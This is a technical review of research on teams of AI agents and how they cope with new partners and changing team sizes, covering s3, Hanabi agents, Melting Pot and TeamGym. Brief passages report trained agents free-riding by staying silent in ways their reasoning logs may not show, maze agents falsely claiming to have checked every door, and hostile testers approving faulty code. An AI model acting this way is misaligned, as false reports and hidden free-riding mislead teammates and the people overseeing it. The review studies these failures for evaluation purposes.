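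1. The team starts with a simple strategy, in which the members answer separately, discuss their answers for two rounds and vote.
2. One member reads transcripts of earlier attempts at a training problem and proposes changes to the strategy. It does this for six rounds, with up to three proposals in each.
3. The team tries each proposal on that problem. If it succeeds, the team also tries the proposal on five other training problems.
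4. The researchers keep up to ten strategies that complement one another on the training problems, and freeze them.

On a new problem, the team runs every strategy to produce candidate answers, and one member picks the answer with the best supporting argument.

Pappu and colleagues used one team for mathematics and physics (o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3) and another for knowledge and logic (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1). The first learned its strategies from 15 problems and the second from 25. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and physics benchmarks and three knowledge and logic benchmarks. The perfect router is a hypothetical selector that picks a correct answer whenever at least one team member, working alone, finds one.

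| Method | Mathematics and physics | Knowledge and logic |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest member alone | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| One model playing every role | 58.7 | 72.1 |
| Three copies of one model, same strategies | 56.0 | 70.9 |
| Perfect router | 59.0 | 79.6 |
| Full team | 66.7 | 72.8 |
| Full team, if it always picked a correct candidate | 75.2 | 87.9 |

The mathematics team beat even the perfect router. In one competition problem, o3-mini found the right method but miscounted, DeepSeek corrected the count, and Claude checked the result, although none of the three had been right at first. The averages are weaker evidence that discussion produced new answers, because the team has ten candidates while the router chooses among only the members' three individual answers. Best-of-N with a matching number of independent answers would be a stricter comparison. The single model playing every role, with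 about the same computing budget as the team, came within a point of it on knowledge and logic.

The knowledge team often produced a correct answer and then failed to choose it. Across all eight benchmarks, teams improved most over their strongest member where outside models were best at telling correct reasoning from incorrect. This ability may also matter for teams whose members change, since a coordinator that can check an answer depends less on knowing which member wrote it.

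Both teams kept the same members throughout, so the strategies were shown to transfer to new problems, not to new partners. The closest test of a change in partners replaced each team with three copies of one model, using the same strategies. Three copies of o3-mini scored 10.7 points lower than the mathematics team, and three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.9 points lower than the knowledge team. The copies were less varied than the original members and had different skills, so it is unclear how much of either loss came from strategies that suited only the original team.

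Some of the strategies refer to particular team members. Under one, the mathematics team gives more weight to agents 0 and 1 and less to agent 2 (DeepSeek) if agent 2 keeps disagreeing. Under another, agents 0 and 1 check disputed steps without agent 2. If a developer replaced DeepSeek with a stronger model, these strategies could reduce the influence of the team's best member.

This kind of dependence is easy to find and correct, unlike a habit stored in a network's weights. A developer could read the strategies and replace "agent 2" with "any agent whose steps fail an independent check". Other strategies don't refer to specific agents, so a new team could try them unchanged. In one of these, the team lists the conditions a valid answer must meet before it accepts a solution.

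## Adding agents after training

A written strategy that mentions "agent 2" may not suit that agent's replacement, and it gives new agents nothing to do if the team grows. Habits stored in a network's weights can have the same weakness. A developer might train a team of four, because larger teams cost more to train, and then want to run twelve agents on a bigger job. Qu and colleagues' warehouse robots still worked when the team grew from four to ten, but all of them did the same job. Adding agents is harder when the members need information from one another.

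*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) distinguishes closed environments, which have a fixed number of teammates, from open ones, where the number can change. Open environments are harder because an agent has to adapt to changes in the number of teammates as well as to their behavior.

### What has to hold at every size

The policy must accept any number of teammates. Many game-playing networks can't, because they have an input of fixed length and one output for each possible action. In Hanabi, a fifth player brings another hand of cards to observe and more hints to choose from, and a network built for four players lacks the inputs and outputs for these. One solution is a graph neural network, which represents each teammate as a node and can process any number of nodes. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) describes GPL,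 a method that uses such a network when the number and type of teammates change during a task. Language models have less trouble with added teammates, since a longer list of them only makes the prompt longer.

The policy also must not depend on particular names or positions. If agent 1 always reports to agent 2 in training, a newly added agent 9 has nobody to report to. Assigning names at random and shuffling the list of teammates during training removes this habit.

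The reward also needs care, at least when a developer trains teams of several sizes or lets a system create its own agents. If the reward is the sum of the agents' scores, eight agents that all find the answer earn twice as much as four, although both teams have solved one problem. Averaging the scores removes this advantage but rewards each agent for being right itself. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, argue that agents would then solve the problem separately and try to talk each other into a consensus. Their method rewards only the team's best result, so an extra agent adds to the reward only if it helps improve that result.

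### Why size matters when everyone holds a piece

Suppose each of N agents knows one fact and some agent has to collect them all. That agent needs N − 1 successful transfers, where a transfer includes sending the fact, reading it and recording it correctly. If each transfer succeeds independently with probability q, the agent ends up with everything with probability

q^(N−1)

For a 90% chance of collecting every fact, the success rate per transfer, q, must be about 0.966 with four agents and about 0.993 with sixteen. The failure rate per transfer therefore has to fall from 3.4% to 0.7%. If q stays at 0.966, the chance of collecting all sixteen facts is only 59%.

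Any member of a team could be the one that collects everything, so the team may have several chances to succeed. Jha and colleagues use this to derive an upper limit on the team's success, the smaller of 1 and N·q^(N−1). The limit eventually falls towards zero as the team grows, but at q = 0.9 it stays at 1 until the team has 35 agents, so it doesn't by itself explain why a team of sixteen would fail.

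Adding agents also increases the number of messages and the number of situations each agent can face. If every agent sends its fact to all the others, four agents produce 12 deliveries and sixteen produce 240. In a team of N agents, each agent's inbox can be in 2^(N−1) states, depending on who has reported, which is 8 with four agents and 32,768 with sixteen. An agent can't learn what to do in each state separately, so it has to learn a rule that holds at any team size, such as waiting until it has heard from N − 1 different senders.

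Independent search does the opposite. If each agent has a probability p = 30% of finding the solution, the best-of-N success rate, 1 − (1 − p)^N, rises from 76% with four agents to 99.7% with sixteen, and the agents don't have to read each other's messages. A communicating team therefore has to beat a baseline that improves as the number of agents grows.

### How s3 works

Jha and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, published s3 in November 2026 to test whether agents can learn to organise themselves in both situations. A team is made up of copies of one language model, with no leader, no roles and no order of turns. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and never sees its teammates' reasoning or the results of their tool calls. It can message one teammate or all of them and read its unread messages, but it doesn't have to do either.

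All the agents work at the same time. When a message arrives, the recipient gets a notice that identifies the sender but omits the content. The system generates text in pieces of at most 1,024 tokens, so a long stretch of reasoning can't block these notices or keep the other agents waiting for the server. For each attempt, it gives the agents new names drawn from agent_1 to agent_64 and shuffles each agent's list of teammates.

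The team's reward is

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the team's token allowance used)

where S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds with half of its allowance earns 0.875. A team that succeeds with all of it earns 0.75, still more than any failure. The formula uses the share of the allowance, so the same degree of thrift earns the same reward at every size.

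The advantage is group-relative, as in GRPO, and compares eight teams that attempt the same problem independently. Training applies a team's advantage to every token that any member generated, including messages. The loss averages over each team's tokens before it averages over teams, so generating more tokens doesn't give a team more influence.

Because the reward depends on how many tokens a team uses, teams keep learning after they all succeed. Suppose seven teams each use 10% of their allowance and the eighth uses 2%. Their rewards are 0.975 and 0.995, but dividing by the standard deviation turns this small difference into advantages of −0.38 and +2.65. This puts strong pressure on an agent to leave out anything its own copies can do without.

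Jha and colleagues compared s3 with several controls:

- **Individual reward.** The agents can exchange messages, but each earns a reward only for its own success.
- **Imitation.** The model learns to copy everything that successful teams did, and ignores failed teams.
- **No messages.** The team reward stays and the messaging tools go.
- **Solo training.** One agent trains alone, and the test runs N independent copies of it as best-of-N.

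The training budgets for s3 and the solo learner match closely. In the search task, each s3 update uses 16 problems and 128 teams of four, or 512 individual attempts. The solo learner gets the same 16 problems, 512 single-agent attempts and the same token allowance per agent. All learners trained for 200 updates, and the teams always had four agents. The researchers then tested the resulting policies with one to sixteen agents on 32 new problems, six times each.

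### Sharing numbers

In the first task, each agent receives a whole number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if any member submits the complete list in ascending order. Sorting is easy, so nearly all the difficulty is in exchanging the numbers and keeping track of them. The model was Qwen3-0.6B.

Before training, teams of four solved 1.6% of problems. After training, teams trained with s3 solved 93%, those trained with imitation solved 35%, and those trained with individual reward solved 13%. Solo training can't serve as a baseline here, because an agent alone can't know the other numbers.

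Early in training, about half of the teams contained an agent that never sent its number, and most of the rest exchanged direct messages. On the same problem, the few teams that used exactly one broadcast per agent succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than teams that exchanged direct messages. More teams then began to broadcast, at first repeatedly, and by the end of training about 80% used exactly one broadcast per agent. The share of agents that read their inbox before sending their own number fell from 20% to 0.4%.

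This exchange could plausibly work at other team sizes, since "broadcast once, then collect everyone's number" doesn't specify a team of four. With six agents, s3 led individual reward by 85 points and imitation by 80. With eight, it led by 55 and 53 points. The eight-agent gaps, combined with the statement that s3 solved more than 25 times as many problems as the best control, imply success rates of about 55% for s3, 2% for imitation and zero for individual reward. With twelve agents, s3 led both controls by 18 points, and with sixteen, all methods performed poorly.

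The decline is steeper than the transfer formula predicts. If one agent does the collecting, 93% success with four agents corresponds to a q of about 0.977. The same q would give 85% with eight agents and 77% with twelve, well above the actual results. If every member instead has an independent chance to collect everything, the predictions fall only to 81% and 60%. So the transfers, or the steps after them, must become less reliable as the team grows.

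Early in training, more than half of the failures in teams of four came from agents that never sent anything. In the second half of training, 71% of s3's failed teams had an agent that received every number but submitted a list with a wrong one. In another 12%, an agent received every number but dropped or duplicated one, or sorted the list wrongly. This suggests that training had largely solved the communication problem, and that the remaining failures came mostly from a small model's difficulty in copying from its own notes. A longer list presumably makes copying harder, so a more capable model might do much better in teams of sixteen without learning to communicate any differently.

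### Why individual rewards led to silence

An agent's own number is useful only to its teammates. When each agent earns a reward only for its own list, it gains nothing by sending its number, but it needs the others' numbers to complete the list. If one agent stays silent, it is the only one that can still complete the list.

Late in training with individual rewards, agents that never sent a message submitted a correct list 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent messages, but their teams succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. Training therefore reinforced silence even though silence hurt the team. By the end, the least active agent sent nothing in 85% of teams, and the second least active sent nothing in 39%. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player does better by letting the others contribute.

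The agents do not seem to have reasoned their way to this. Those that never sent a message mentioned rewards or credit in only 1% of their turns, and they planned to send their number in 47%. Many had been interrupted by a teammate's message during their first turn and went on to deal with their inbox. Of the agents interrupted this way, 54% never sent their number, compared with 16% of the others. Training with individual rewards did not correct this lapse. With the team reward, agents learned to think for only about 65 words before sending, down from at least 700, so they sent their numbers before anything could interrupt them.

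For a developer, this means that a log of the agents' reasoning might not reveal free-riding. Counting who sends what would.

### Hugging Face's smaller version

On 26 November 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, published an adaptation of the number-sharing experiment in *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs*, the first part of a series on building such teams with small, affordable models. The example takes about five hours on two H200 graphics processors and costs roughly $50.

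In the larger main run, four copies of Qwen3-0.6B trained for 75 updates on eight H200 processors, according to 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026). The success rate in training rose from 6.6% over the first five updates to 82.3% over the last five, while tokens per attempt fell by 37%, from about 12,800 to 8,000. The team solved 26 of 32 new problems, or 81%. A shorter run of 50 updates on two H100s reached a 60.9% success rate on new problems.

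The rise in success supports the original result, but the team had not learned to communicate in the same way. At the end of the run, only 18% of teams used exactly one broadcast per agent, and the average team sent 6.3 messages. The s3 teams went through a similar stage of repeated broadcasts before reaching their final exchange, so this run probably stopped before the habit had settled.

智东西 also compares the trained team with repeated attempts by the early team. The early team solved 37.5% of problems at least once in eight attempts, using about 13 times as many tokens as a single attempt after training. This shows what training added to the team, but not how the team compares with agents working alone. Hugging Face leaves that comparison to later posts on tasks that one agent can solve. The reported tests all used four copies of the trained model, so they provide no evidence about larger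 teams or new partners.

### Searching a maze together

In s3's second task, any agent can succeed alone. Four copies of Qwen3-1.7B look for the exit of a branching maze with 391 rooms and 27 possible exits. The shortest route takes 30 moves, and a full search takes up to 780, more than an agent can usually make. Every agent sees a room's doors in the same order, so agents that search in the same way tend to take the same branch.

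The models first learned from scripted demonstrations in smaller mazes. In the team version, the scripted explorers announced which branch they were taking and which branches they had finished. The solo version used the same mazes without messages. The table shows the percentage of new mazes solved with four agents, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
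| s3 | 84.9 | 89.6 |
| Individual reward, with messages | 84.9 | 90.6 |
| Team reward, no messages | 69.8 | 70.3 |
| Solo, best-of-four | 81.8 | 80.2 |
| s3 without demonstrations | 2.6 | 13.5 |
| Solo without demonstrations, best-of-four | 12.0 | 15.1 |

Removing messages lowered success by 19 points, but that figure overstates their value. The agents without messages had learned from the team demonstrations, and they favoured the first door. Even late in training, they solved only 52% of mazes with the exit behind the third door. Solo-trained agents happened to spread almost evenly over the three doors. The often-quoted finding that communication nearly halves repeated work also comes from the comparison with the team without messages.

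Best-of-four is the fairer baseline, and s3 beat it by 9.4 points. This difference was significant before correction for multiple comparisons but not after. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons in a group, here two, which raises the p-value for this difference from about 0.03 to 0.06. The result still suggests an advantage for s3 and is not evidence of no effect. The next table gives s3's lead at each size, with standard errors.

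| Agents | s3's lead over best-of-N, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 ± 1.9 |
| 2 | +4.7 ± 3.2 |
| 4 | +9.4 ± 3.1 |
| 6 | +7.3 ± 1.7 |
| 8 | +0.5 ± 1.9 |
| 12 | −1.6 ± 0.7 |
| 16 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

With six agents, more than the team was trained with, the s3 agents' lead over independent agents was smaller but more consistent, and it remained significant after correction. With eight or more agents, independent search solved nearly everything, which left little room for improvement. Communication mainly let a smaller team perform about as well as a larger one. Four s3 agents nearly matched six independent agents, and six nearly matched eight.

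In the top row, the share of mazes solved by an s3 agent working alone was 8.3 points lower than for an agent that had trained alone. Team training had made the s3 agent better at working with others but worse at working alone, which matters if a deployed team can shrink.

Much of the cooperation in the maze came from the demonstrations. The trained agents kept the demonstrations' two message formats, one for claiming a branch and one for reporting it finished, and teams trained without demonstrations did no better than best-of-four. The demonstrations may also explain why individual rewards did no harm. The attempt ends when the first agent reaches the exit, so under individual rewards at most one agent earns anything and teammates are partly rivals, even though, as Jha and colleagues point out, a teammate's report helps an agent reach the exit itself. Agents that already knew how to send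 reports may not have unlearned it in 200 updates.

### Teammates that are always copies

The evidence for s3 comes from two tasks, small models and one training run per condition. Each significance test used six repetitions with the same trained policy, so the tests don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

The more important limit for partner generalisation is that every added agent is another copy of the trained model. Random names prevent an agent from relying on a partner's name, but it can still rely on the partner's habits. Halfway through training, the number-sharing agents' messages typically contained a number and a request for the other agent's number. By the end, most messages had dropped the request and shrunk from 74 characters to 41, as expected with a reward that favours brevity. Copies that all send their numbers unprompted don't need the request, but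 a model from another company might wait for it before sending its own number.

The maze agents also depend on how honest and careful their teammates are. When an agent reported a branch as finished after visiting every room in it, the report was never false. When it had seen half of the branch or less, the exit was in that branch 13% of the time, and in most of these false reports the agent still said it had checked every door. Teams in which someone read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, against 89% for the rest. A less careful newcomer could make a team that trusts such reports fail much more often.

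### Several trained agents among strangers

Work on small game-playing agents had already combined a changing line-up with unfamiliar partners. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2024) considers a team of M agents in which the developer controls N and somebody else controls the rest. This is ordinary joint training when N = M and ordinary ad hoc teamwork when N = 1. In the paper's example, lifting a box in a warehouse takes three robots, some from one company and some from another. Training aims to maximize expected reward over the mixtures of agents that may occur.

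A small game shows why training a single adaptable agent and using as many copies as needed can fail. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one chooses 1. Unfamiliar agents choose 1 a third of the time.

With one controlled agent and two strangers, the team wins 4/9 of the time whatever the controlled agent does. If it chooses 0, the team wins only if exactly one stranger chooses 1, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it chooses 1, the team wins only if both strangers choose 0, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Training therefore does not favor any policy over another.

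Now let the developer control two agents. If both independently choose 1 with probability p, the team wins with probability

(1 − p)(1/3 + p)

The best value, at p = 1/3, is again 4/9. An agent that learned "always choose 1" would do as well as any other on its own, but two copies of it would lose every time. If one agent always chooses 0 and the other always chooses 1, the team wins whenever the stranger chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time. Agents can learn this division of work only by training together, and copies of one network also need something to distinguish them. Names are useful for this, as long as no name has a fixed meaning.

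POAM, the method Wang and colleagues propose, trains the controlled agents alongside varying numbers of uncontrolled teammates. Each controlled agent has a network that summarises what it has observed of the team so far, and its policy uses this summary to adapt. The network learns by predicting what teammates see and do. All controlled agents share their weights. At the start of each game, the system draws the number of controlled agents, N, at random from 1 to M − 1, where M is the team size, and fills the remaining places with agents from teams trained by five other algorithms.

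The tests used a chase with three predators and four StarCraft battles with teams of three to ten units. POAM ended with higher rewards than every baseline on three of the five tasks. On the other two, the version without its teammate model eventually caught up. Copies of an agent trained as the only controlled member did well on some tasks but not consistently, as the small game would suggest. POAM's scores fell with unfamiliar teammates from new training runs, but on three tasks they stayed significantly above those of the version without the teammate model.

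Wang and colleagues score a pair of teams by testing every possible mixture of their agents and averaging the results. For a team of five, the mixtures range from one controlled agent with four unfamiliar agents to four controlled agents with one unfamiliar agent. This score covers more than ordinary cross-play between two agents, but the average can look good even when one mixture fails.

The total team size stayed the same within each task, so these tests varied the number of strangers rather than the number of agents. The agents could not communicate, and the controlled agents were all of the same kind. Wang and colleagues expect POAM may do badly where agents need clearly different roles.

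### A Hanabi agent for two to five players

In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) changed the team size. Hanabi's rules are the same for any number of players, but the best strategy depends on team size. The team has eight hint tokens whether it has two players or five, so each player can expect fewer hints in a larger game. Some conventions work at any team size. For example, each colour has only one 5, so a player who learns that a card is a 5 should never discard it.

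The R3D2 agent receives the state of the game as text. Adding a player adds a line to this description, whereas in a string of numbers it would change the meaning of every position. Actions are also text, such as "reveal blue 2" for a hint about blue to player 2. The network reads each legal action separately and estimates its value in the current situation, so the number of actions can vary. R3D2 learns by self-play, either with one team size or with all sizes from two to five players at once.

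For the size tests, the researchers formed teams of players from separate training runs, some trained at the size being played and others at a different size. R3D2 agents cooperated well in these teams, and those trained in larger games generally did better at other sizes than those trained in smaller ones. The agent trained at all sizes was competitive at each, with no more training than agents trained at a single size. A version with text observations but a fixed list of actions transferred less well, particularly from larger games to smaller ones, so both parts of the redesign seem to matter.

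R3D2 also worked with new partners. In two-player games, its scores with agents from other R3D2 runs were about as high as in self-play, although it had trained without varied partners or relabelled colours. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text makes equivalent situations look alike, since descriptions of two positions that differ only in colour share nearly all their words. R3D2 did particularly well with agents trained by Off-Belief Learning, a method that discourages private conventions. The version trained on games of all sizes did better with other algorithms' agents than the two-player specialists did. Training on several game sizes may therefore also prepare an agent for new partners, perhaps because it encounters more varied play.

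That last comparison is tentative because each method was run only three times. The Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning partners could play only two-player games, so in games with more players, R3D2 was tested with other R3D2 agents instead.

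## Testing with teammates and teams the system has not met

R3D2's results do not show how well it would play a four-player game with unfamiliar teammates. Anyone judging a claim that a system generalises, such as a company about to deploy a trained team of AI agents, should check that the tests changed the same things that will change in use.

### State which change the system should survive

"Works with new partners" could refer to a tester from another training run, a tester built on another company's model, or two extra coders. To make the claim testable, the developer has to state what changes, what stays the same and what score would count as failure. For the software team, the claim might be: "With a tester built on any of four named model families, and the same planner, coder, roles and message channels, the team passes at least 65% of website requests." The developer should write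 the claim down before testing, because afterwards it is tempting to leave out the model family that did badly.

New tasks and new partners need separate tests, because if a team meets both at once, a low score could come from either. A change of task can remove most of the benefit of training even for an agent working alone. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained single agents in one of five environments, including a simulated web shop and a simulated household, and tested each agent in all five. On average, agents built on Qwen2.5-7B gained about 41 points in the environment they had trained in and 3.4 points in the others. Training one agent in a grid world lowered its web shop score from 28.6 to 10.3.

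### Build test partners outside the training pipeline

Partners from the training pipeline tend to share its habits, so test partners should come from other algorithms, other companies' models or people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, offer a toolkit that generates them for Overcooked and a football simulator:

1. List events that a partner might care about, such as picking up a dish.
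2. Give each candidate partner the reward r + φ·w. Here r is the team's ordinary reward, φ records which events happened, and w holds randomly drawn weights. The ordinary reward discourages sabotage, and limits on the weights rule out very strange habits.
3. Train each candidate with a teammate that receives only the ordinary reward. This teammate serves as the candidate's approximate best response.
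4. Keep a set of candidates whose best responses differ as much as possible, and add earlier, weaker copies of them.

Like adversarial diversity, the last step looks for partners that need different teammates. The toolkit represents each best response as a vector θ of how often it triggers each event. It then fills a matrix K with the products θᵢ·θⱼ and looks for the set of candidates whose part of K has the largest determinant. For two vectors of length 1 whose product is c, the determinant is 1 − c². This is 0 if the vectors are the same and 1 if the best responses have no events in common, so the method tends to avoid partners whose best responses are nearly the same.

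Wang and colleagues ranked five training methods using the toolkit's partners and compared the result with a ranking made using people. In the Counter Circuit kitchen, the two rankings were identical, a rank correlation of 1.0. Rankings made using imitations of human players had a correlation of 0.6 with the human ranking, and those made using ordinary self-play agents only 0.1. In Coordination Ring, the correlation was 0.9 for both the toolkit's partners and the imitations, and 0.7 for self-play agents. This evidence is encouraging but modest, because it covers only five methods in two kitchens, and plain self-play ranked last with every kind of partner.

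Games with people are the best test of an agent that will work with people, but they are expensive and hard to repeat. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human Hanabi players from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live. Networks that only copied human moves made poor partners. When three of them played together, about 71% of games ended with a score of zero, because they blundered in situations missing from the data. In a test with such partners, their mistakes would lower the agent's score. The researchers trained the networks further in self-play, with a penalty for departing from human play. Zero scores fell to 0.27% of three-player games, and the two-player stand-ins still predicted 63% of human moves, 3 to 8 percentage points less than networks trained only to copy.

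Developers cannot train with the stand-ins, which run on the organisers' server. An entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. For training, the organisers released only 3,079 of the human games.

In the two-player Hanabi results published in June 2025, Off-Belief Learning scored highest, with 21.04 points, and used no human data. The stand-ins for human players averaged 22.76 when playing with each other. A best response to an imitator trained on the released games scored 19.41, fictitious co-play 14.01, Other-Play 13.91 and plain self-play 10.16. The language model DeepSeek-R1, which was not trained on Hanabi, scored 5.43, or 9.91 when its prompt described the human players' conventions. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest three-player score, 14.62, but that score came from only 100 games, and Off-Belief Learning was not included in the three-player results.

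The stand-ins have not yet played with people, so it is uncertain how closely they resemble a person meeting an unfamiliar partner. All the human games came from one community whose players share a set of conventions, so an agent could score well on this test and still confuse someone who learned Hanabi without them.

### Freeze the system, then replace members

Before a newcomer joins, the developer should freeze the weights, prompts and written strategies of the remaining agents. Otherwise the test measures how fast the team can retrain, as in Xie and colleagues' replacement experiments. If the deployed agents keep a memory of earlier work, the developer can leave it on but should report results from the first meeting separately from later ones.

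Replacing one member at a time shows where the team depends on the original member. Replacing several at once shows whether the combined damage is greater than the sum of the separate damages, as it could be if the planner and coder had together been covering for a weak tester. A team with three roles and one newcomer available for each has 2³ = 8 possible line-ups, including the original. With three newcomers for each role, the number rises to 4³ = 64, so a large test may have to use only a sample of the line-ups.

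Melting Pot, a test suite from DeepMind, made this kind of mixing systematic for game-playing agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) calls the agents under test the focal population and the unfamiliar agents the background population. A test scenario puts both into a game that the focal agents know from training. The focal agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode, where they have to notice and follow the background agents' conventions. In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of the same focal policy, which would expose an agent that always waits for others to do the work.

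With m focal agents, the score is the average of their expected returns:

R = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ, summed over focal agents only

Focal agents can therefore raise the score at the strangers' expense. Leibo and colleagues suggest the strangers' average return as a secondary measure, which would reveal when this happens.

The suite draws each focal agent independently from the trained population, which by design penalises teams with a fixed division of labour. A software team tested this way might end up with two coders and no tester. This test is sensible for a fleet of self-driving cars, Leibo and colleagues' example, but too harsh for a team whose developer assigns the roles.

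The first version of Melting Pot had more than 80 scenarios, in games for two to sixteen players. Agents trained to maximise the group's total reward often coped less well with unfamiliar agents than those trained to maximise their own reward, so training a team on a shared reward may make it worse at working with outsiders. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) enlarged the suite to over 50 games and 250 scenarios. Researchers still use it as a benchmark. For example, in *Dreaming of Others* (2026), Leroy-Stone proposes a method for modelling teammates and plans to test it in Melting Pot and Overcooked.

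The Concordia contest, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, applied the same design to language-model agents whose interests only partly overlap. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes five settings, including haggling, choosing a pub and collective action by workers. Contestants developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers ranked the agents on held-out ones. The five best then played each other in a final. Background agents followed strategies such as naive altruism, stubbornness and cooperation only if others cooperated. Some agents did moderately well at negotiation but struggled to persuade others or enforce a norm.

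Contestants wrote only the code around the language model, so nobody could win by bringing a stronger model. The ranking therefore compares single-agent designs, and no entrant's weights had adapted to a training partner.

### Include weak and unhelpful partners

In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, a short position paper without experiments, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) point out that an agent may need to treat a hostile teammate differently from an unskilled one. When an unskilled tester misses half of the faults, the coder can help by running more checks itself, but when a hostile tester approves faulty programs on purpose, the coder should stop relying on its reports. A test must include both kinds of tester to show whether the coder can tell them apart.

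Experiments with TeamGym show that a teammate can also harm a team by having nothing useful to say. For *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 341 test problems from 12 collections of legal, financial, medical and software documents. For nearly every problem, they identified a set of facts that together settle the answer and are all needed. They then compared one model that had all the facts, a team whose members each had one fact, and a team whose members had to find their facts in longer documents. Across eight models, spreading the facts over a team lowered success by 22.9 points, and hiding them in documents lowered it by a further 19.9.

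In 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues gave one team member all but one of the facts and left some members with none. The team succeeded 69.7% of the time. When the members without facts received documents to read, success fell to 22.5%, although the other members had the same information as before. The researchers then deleted the messages from members without facts, left the rest unchanged, and reran the final decision. Success rose from 21.2% to 68.9%, so the deleted messages had misled the decision maker. It is unclear whether their length or their content misled it.

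Replacing one member can also change when a team's members should answer. With Qwen3 models in every position, teams did better when members answered in turn than when they all answered at once. When GPT-5.5 took over only the final decision, answering at once worked best. A schedule tuned for the original team may therefore work less well for the new one.

GPT-5.5 also made decisions using messages from a team that Park and colleagues had trained, some written before the training and some after. On one collection of financial problems, it scored 12.6 points higher with the later messages, so the trained agents had evidently not developed a private code there. On a second collection, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.5 could not ask questions or reply, so this does not test whether the team can understand and respond to an outside agent.

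### Measure cooperation against the best response

ROTATE defines regret as the score that the partner's best response achieves minus the team's score. ZSC-Eval instead divides the team's score by the best response's score and calls the ratio best-response proximity.

In this invented example, the software team's planner and coder stay frozen and work with three testers. The best response to each tester is a planner and coder trained specifically for that tester.

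| Tester | Team's success | Success with the best response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one from training | 80% | 82% | 0.98 |
| From another model family | 61% | 78% | 0.78 |
| Untrained | 55% | 70% | 0.79 |

The first fall in success comes mostly from worse cooperation, and the second comes from a weaker partner. If the team had cooperated with the second tester as well as with the first, it would have reached 0.98 × 78%, or about 76%. The second tester's lower ceiling therefore accounts for only 4 of the 19 points lost, and worse cooperation accounts for the other 15. Between the second and third testers, success falls by another 6 points while the ratio hardly changes. At the second tester's ratio, a partner with a ceiling of 70% would give about 55%, which is what the team achieved.

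With 200 requests for each figure, the ratios have standard errors of about 0.05. The fall from 0.98 to 0.78 would be fairly clear, but the true ratios behind 0.78 and 0.79 could easily differ by 0.1 in either direction. The ceilings are also estimates. If the developer stops training a best response too early, the ceiling will be too low and the ratio too high. Where such training costs too much, the developer can instead set the ceiling at the best score that any known team has reached with the same tester, though the true ratio may be lower.

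The ratio can show weaknesses that raw scores do not. In Overcooked, Wang and colleagues found that existing training methods fell further short of the best response with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones. Larger training populations also helped less with experts, probably because those populations contained too few different kinds of expert. In football, plain self-play reached a ratio of 0.20, while six other methods reached between 0.66 and 0.81.

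The choice of task matters as much as the choice of partner. The methods differed little in the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens, where even plain self-play did well. The differences grew when Wang and colleagues added recipes or made the cooks pass ingredients in both directions. A high ratio on a task that needs little coordination is therefore weak evidence that a system can work with new partners.

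### Compare the team with agents that work alone

A team can cooperate well with a newcomer and still be a poor use of its token budget. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a single agent with a third of the software team's budget solves 40% of requests. If attempts are independent, at least one of three such agents will solve a request about 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³). The team does slightly better than this with its training tester, at 80%, but clearly worse with either newcomer. Even a team perfectly adapted to the tester from the other model family would only match the three separate agents. A company that can recognise a correct program would do better to run three agents separately.

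If nobody can pick out the correct answer, best-of-N can't be used, and the fair comparison is one agent with the whole team's budget. That agent also needs its own training, like the solo controls in the s3 experiments.

A team's advantage over a single agent can disappear when the model changes. TeamBench tests planners, executors and verifiers in separate containers on software, data and incident-response tasks. On its May 2026 leaderboard, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 12.2% alone and 28.9% as a full team. Claude Opus 4.7 rose only from 35.6% to 37.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini fell from 33.3% to 28.9%. These scores are all multiples of 1/90, which suggests that each comes from 90 test runs and that the gain for Opus would be two tasks.

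### Repeat the training and report every pairing

Testing a single trained team does not show how much results vary between training runs. Park and colleagues trained a shared policy three times and tested it on financial problems for teams of four. The score rose from 25.5% to an average of 40.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points between runs. On validation problems from the same collection, with the familiar team sizes of two or three, the standard deviation was only 3.2 points.

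In that experiment, the training problems from this collection had two or three participants. But the policy also trained on a second collection, whose validation teams had up to eight, so it had probably practised in teams of four or more. The result is good evidence that cooperation carried over to larger teams on this kind of problem, but weaker evidence about team sizes the agents had never trained in.

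A report should give the score of every pairing, in a cross-play matrix where possible, because an average can hide complete failures. Other-Play's two-player Hanabi games with the human stand-ins had a mean score of 13.91 but a median of 19. Many of those games must have scored very low, most likely because a third mistake ended them with a score of zero.

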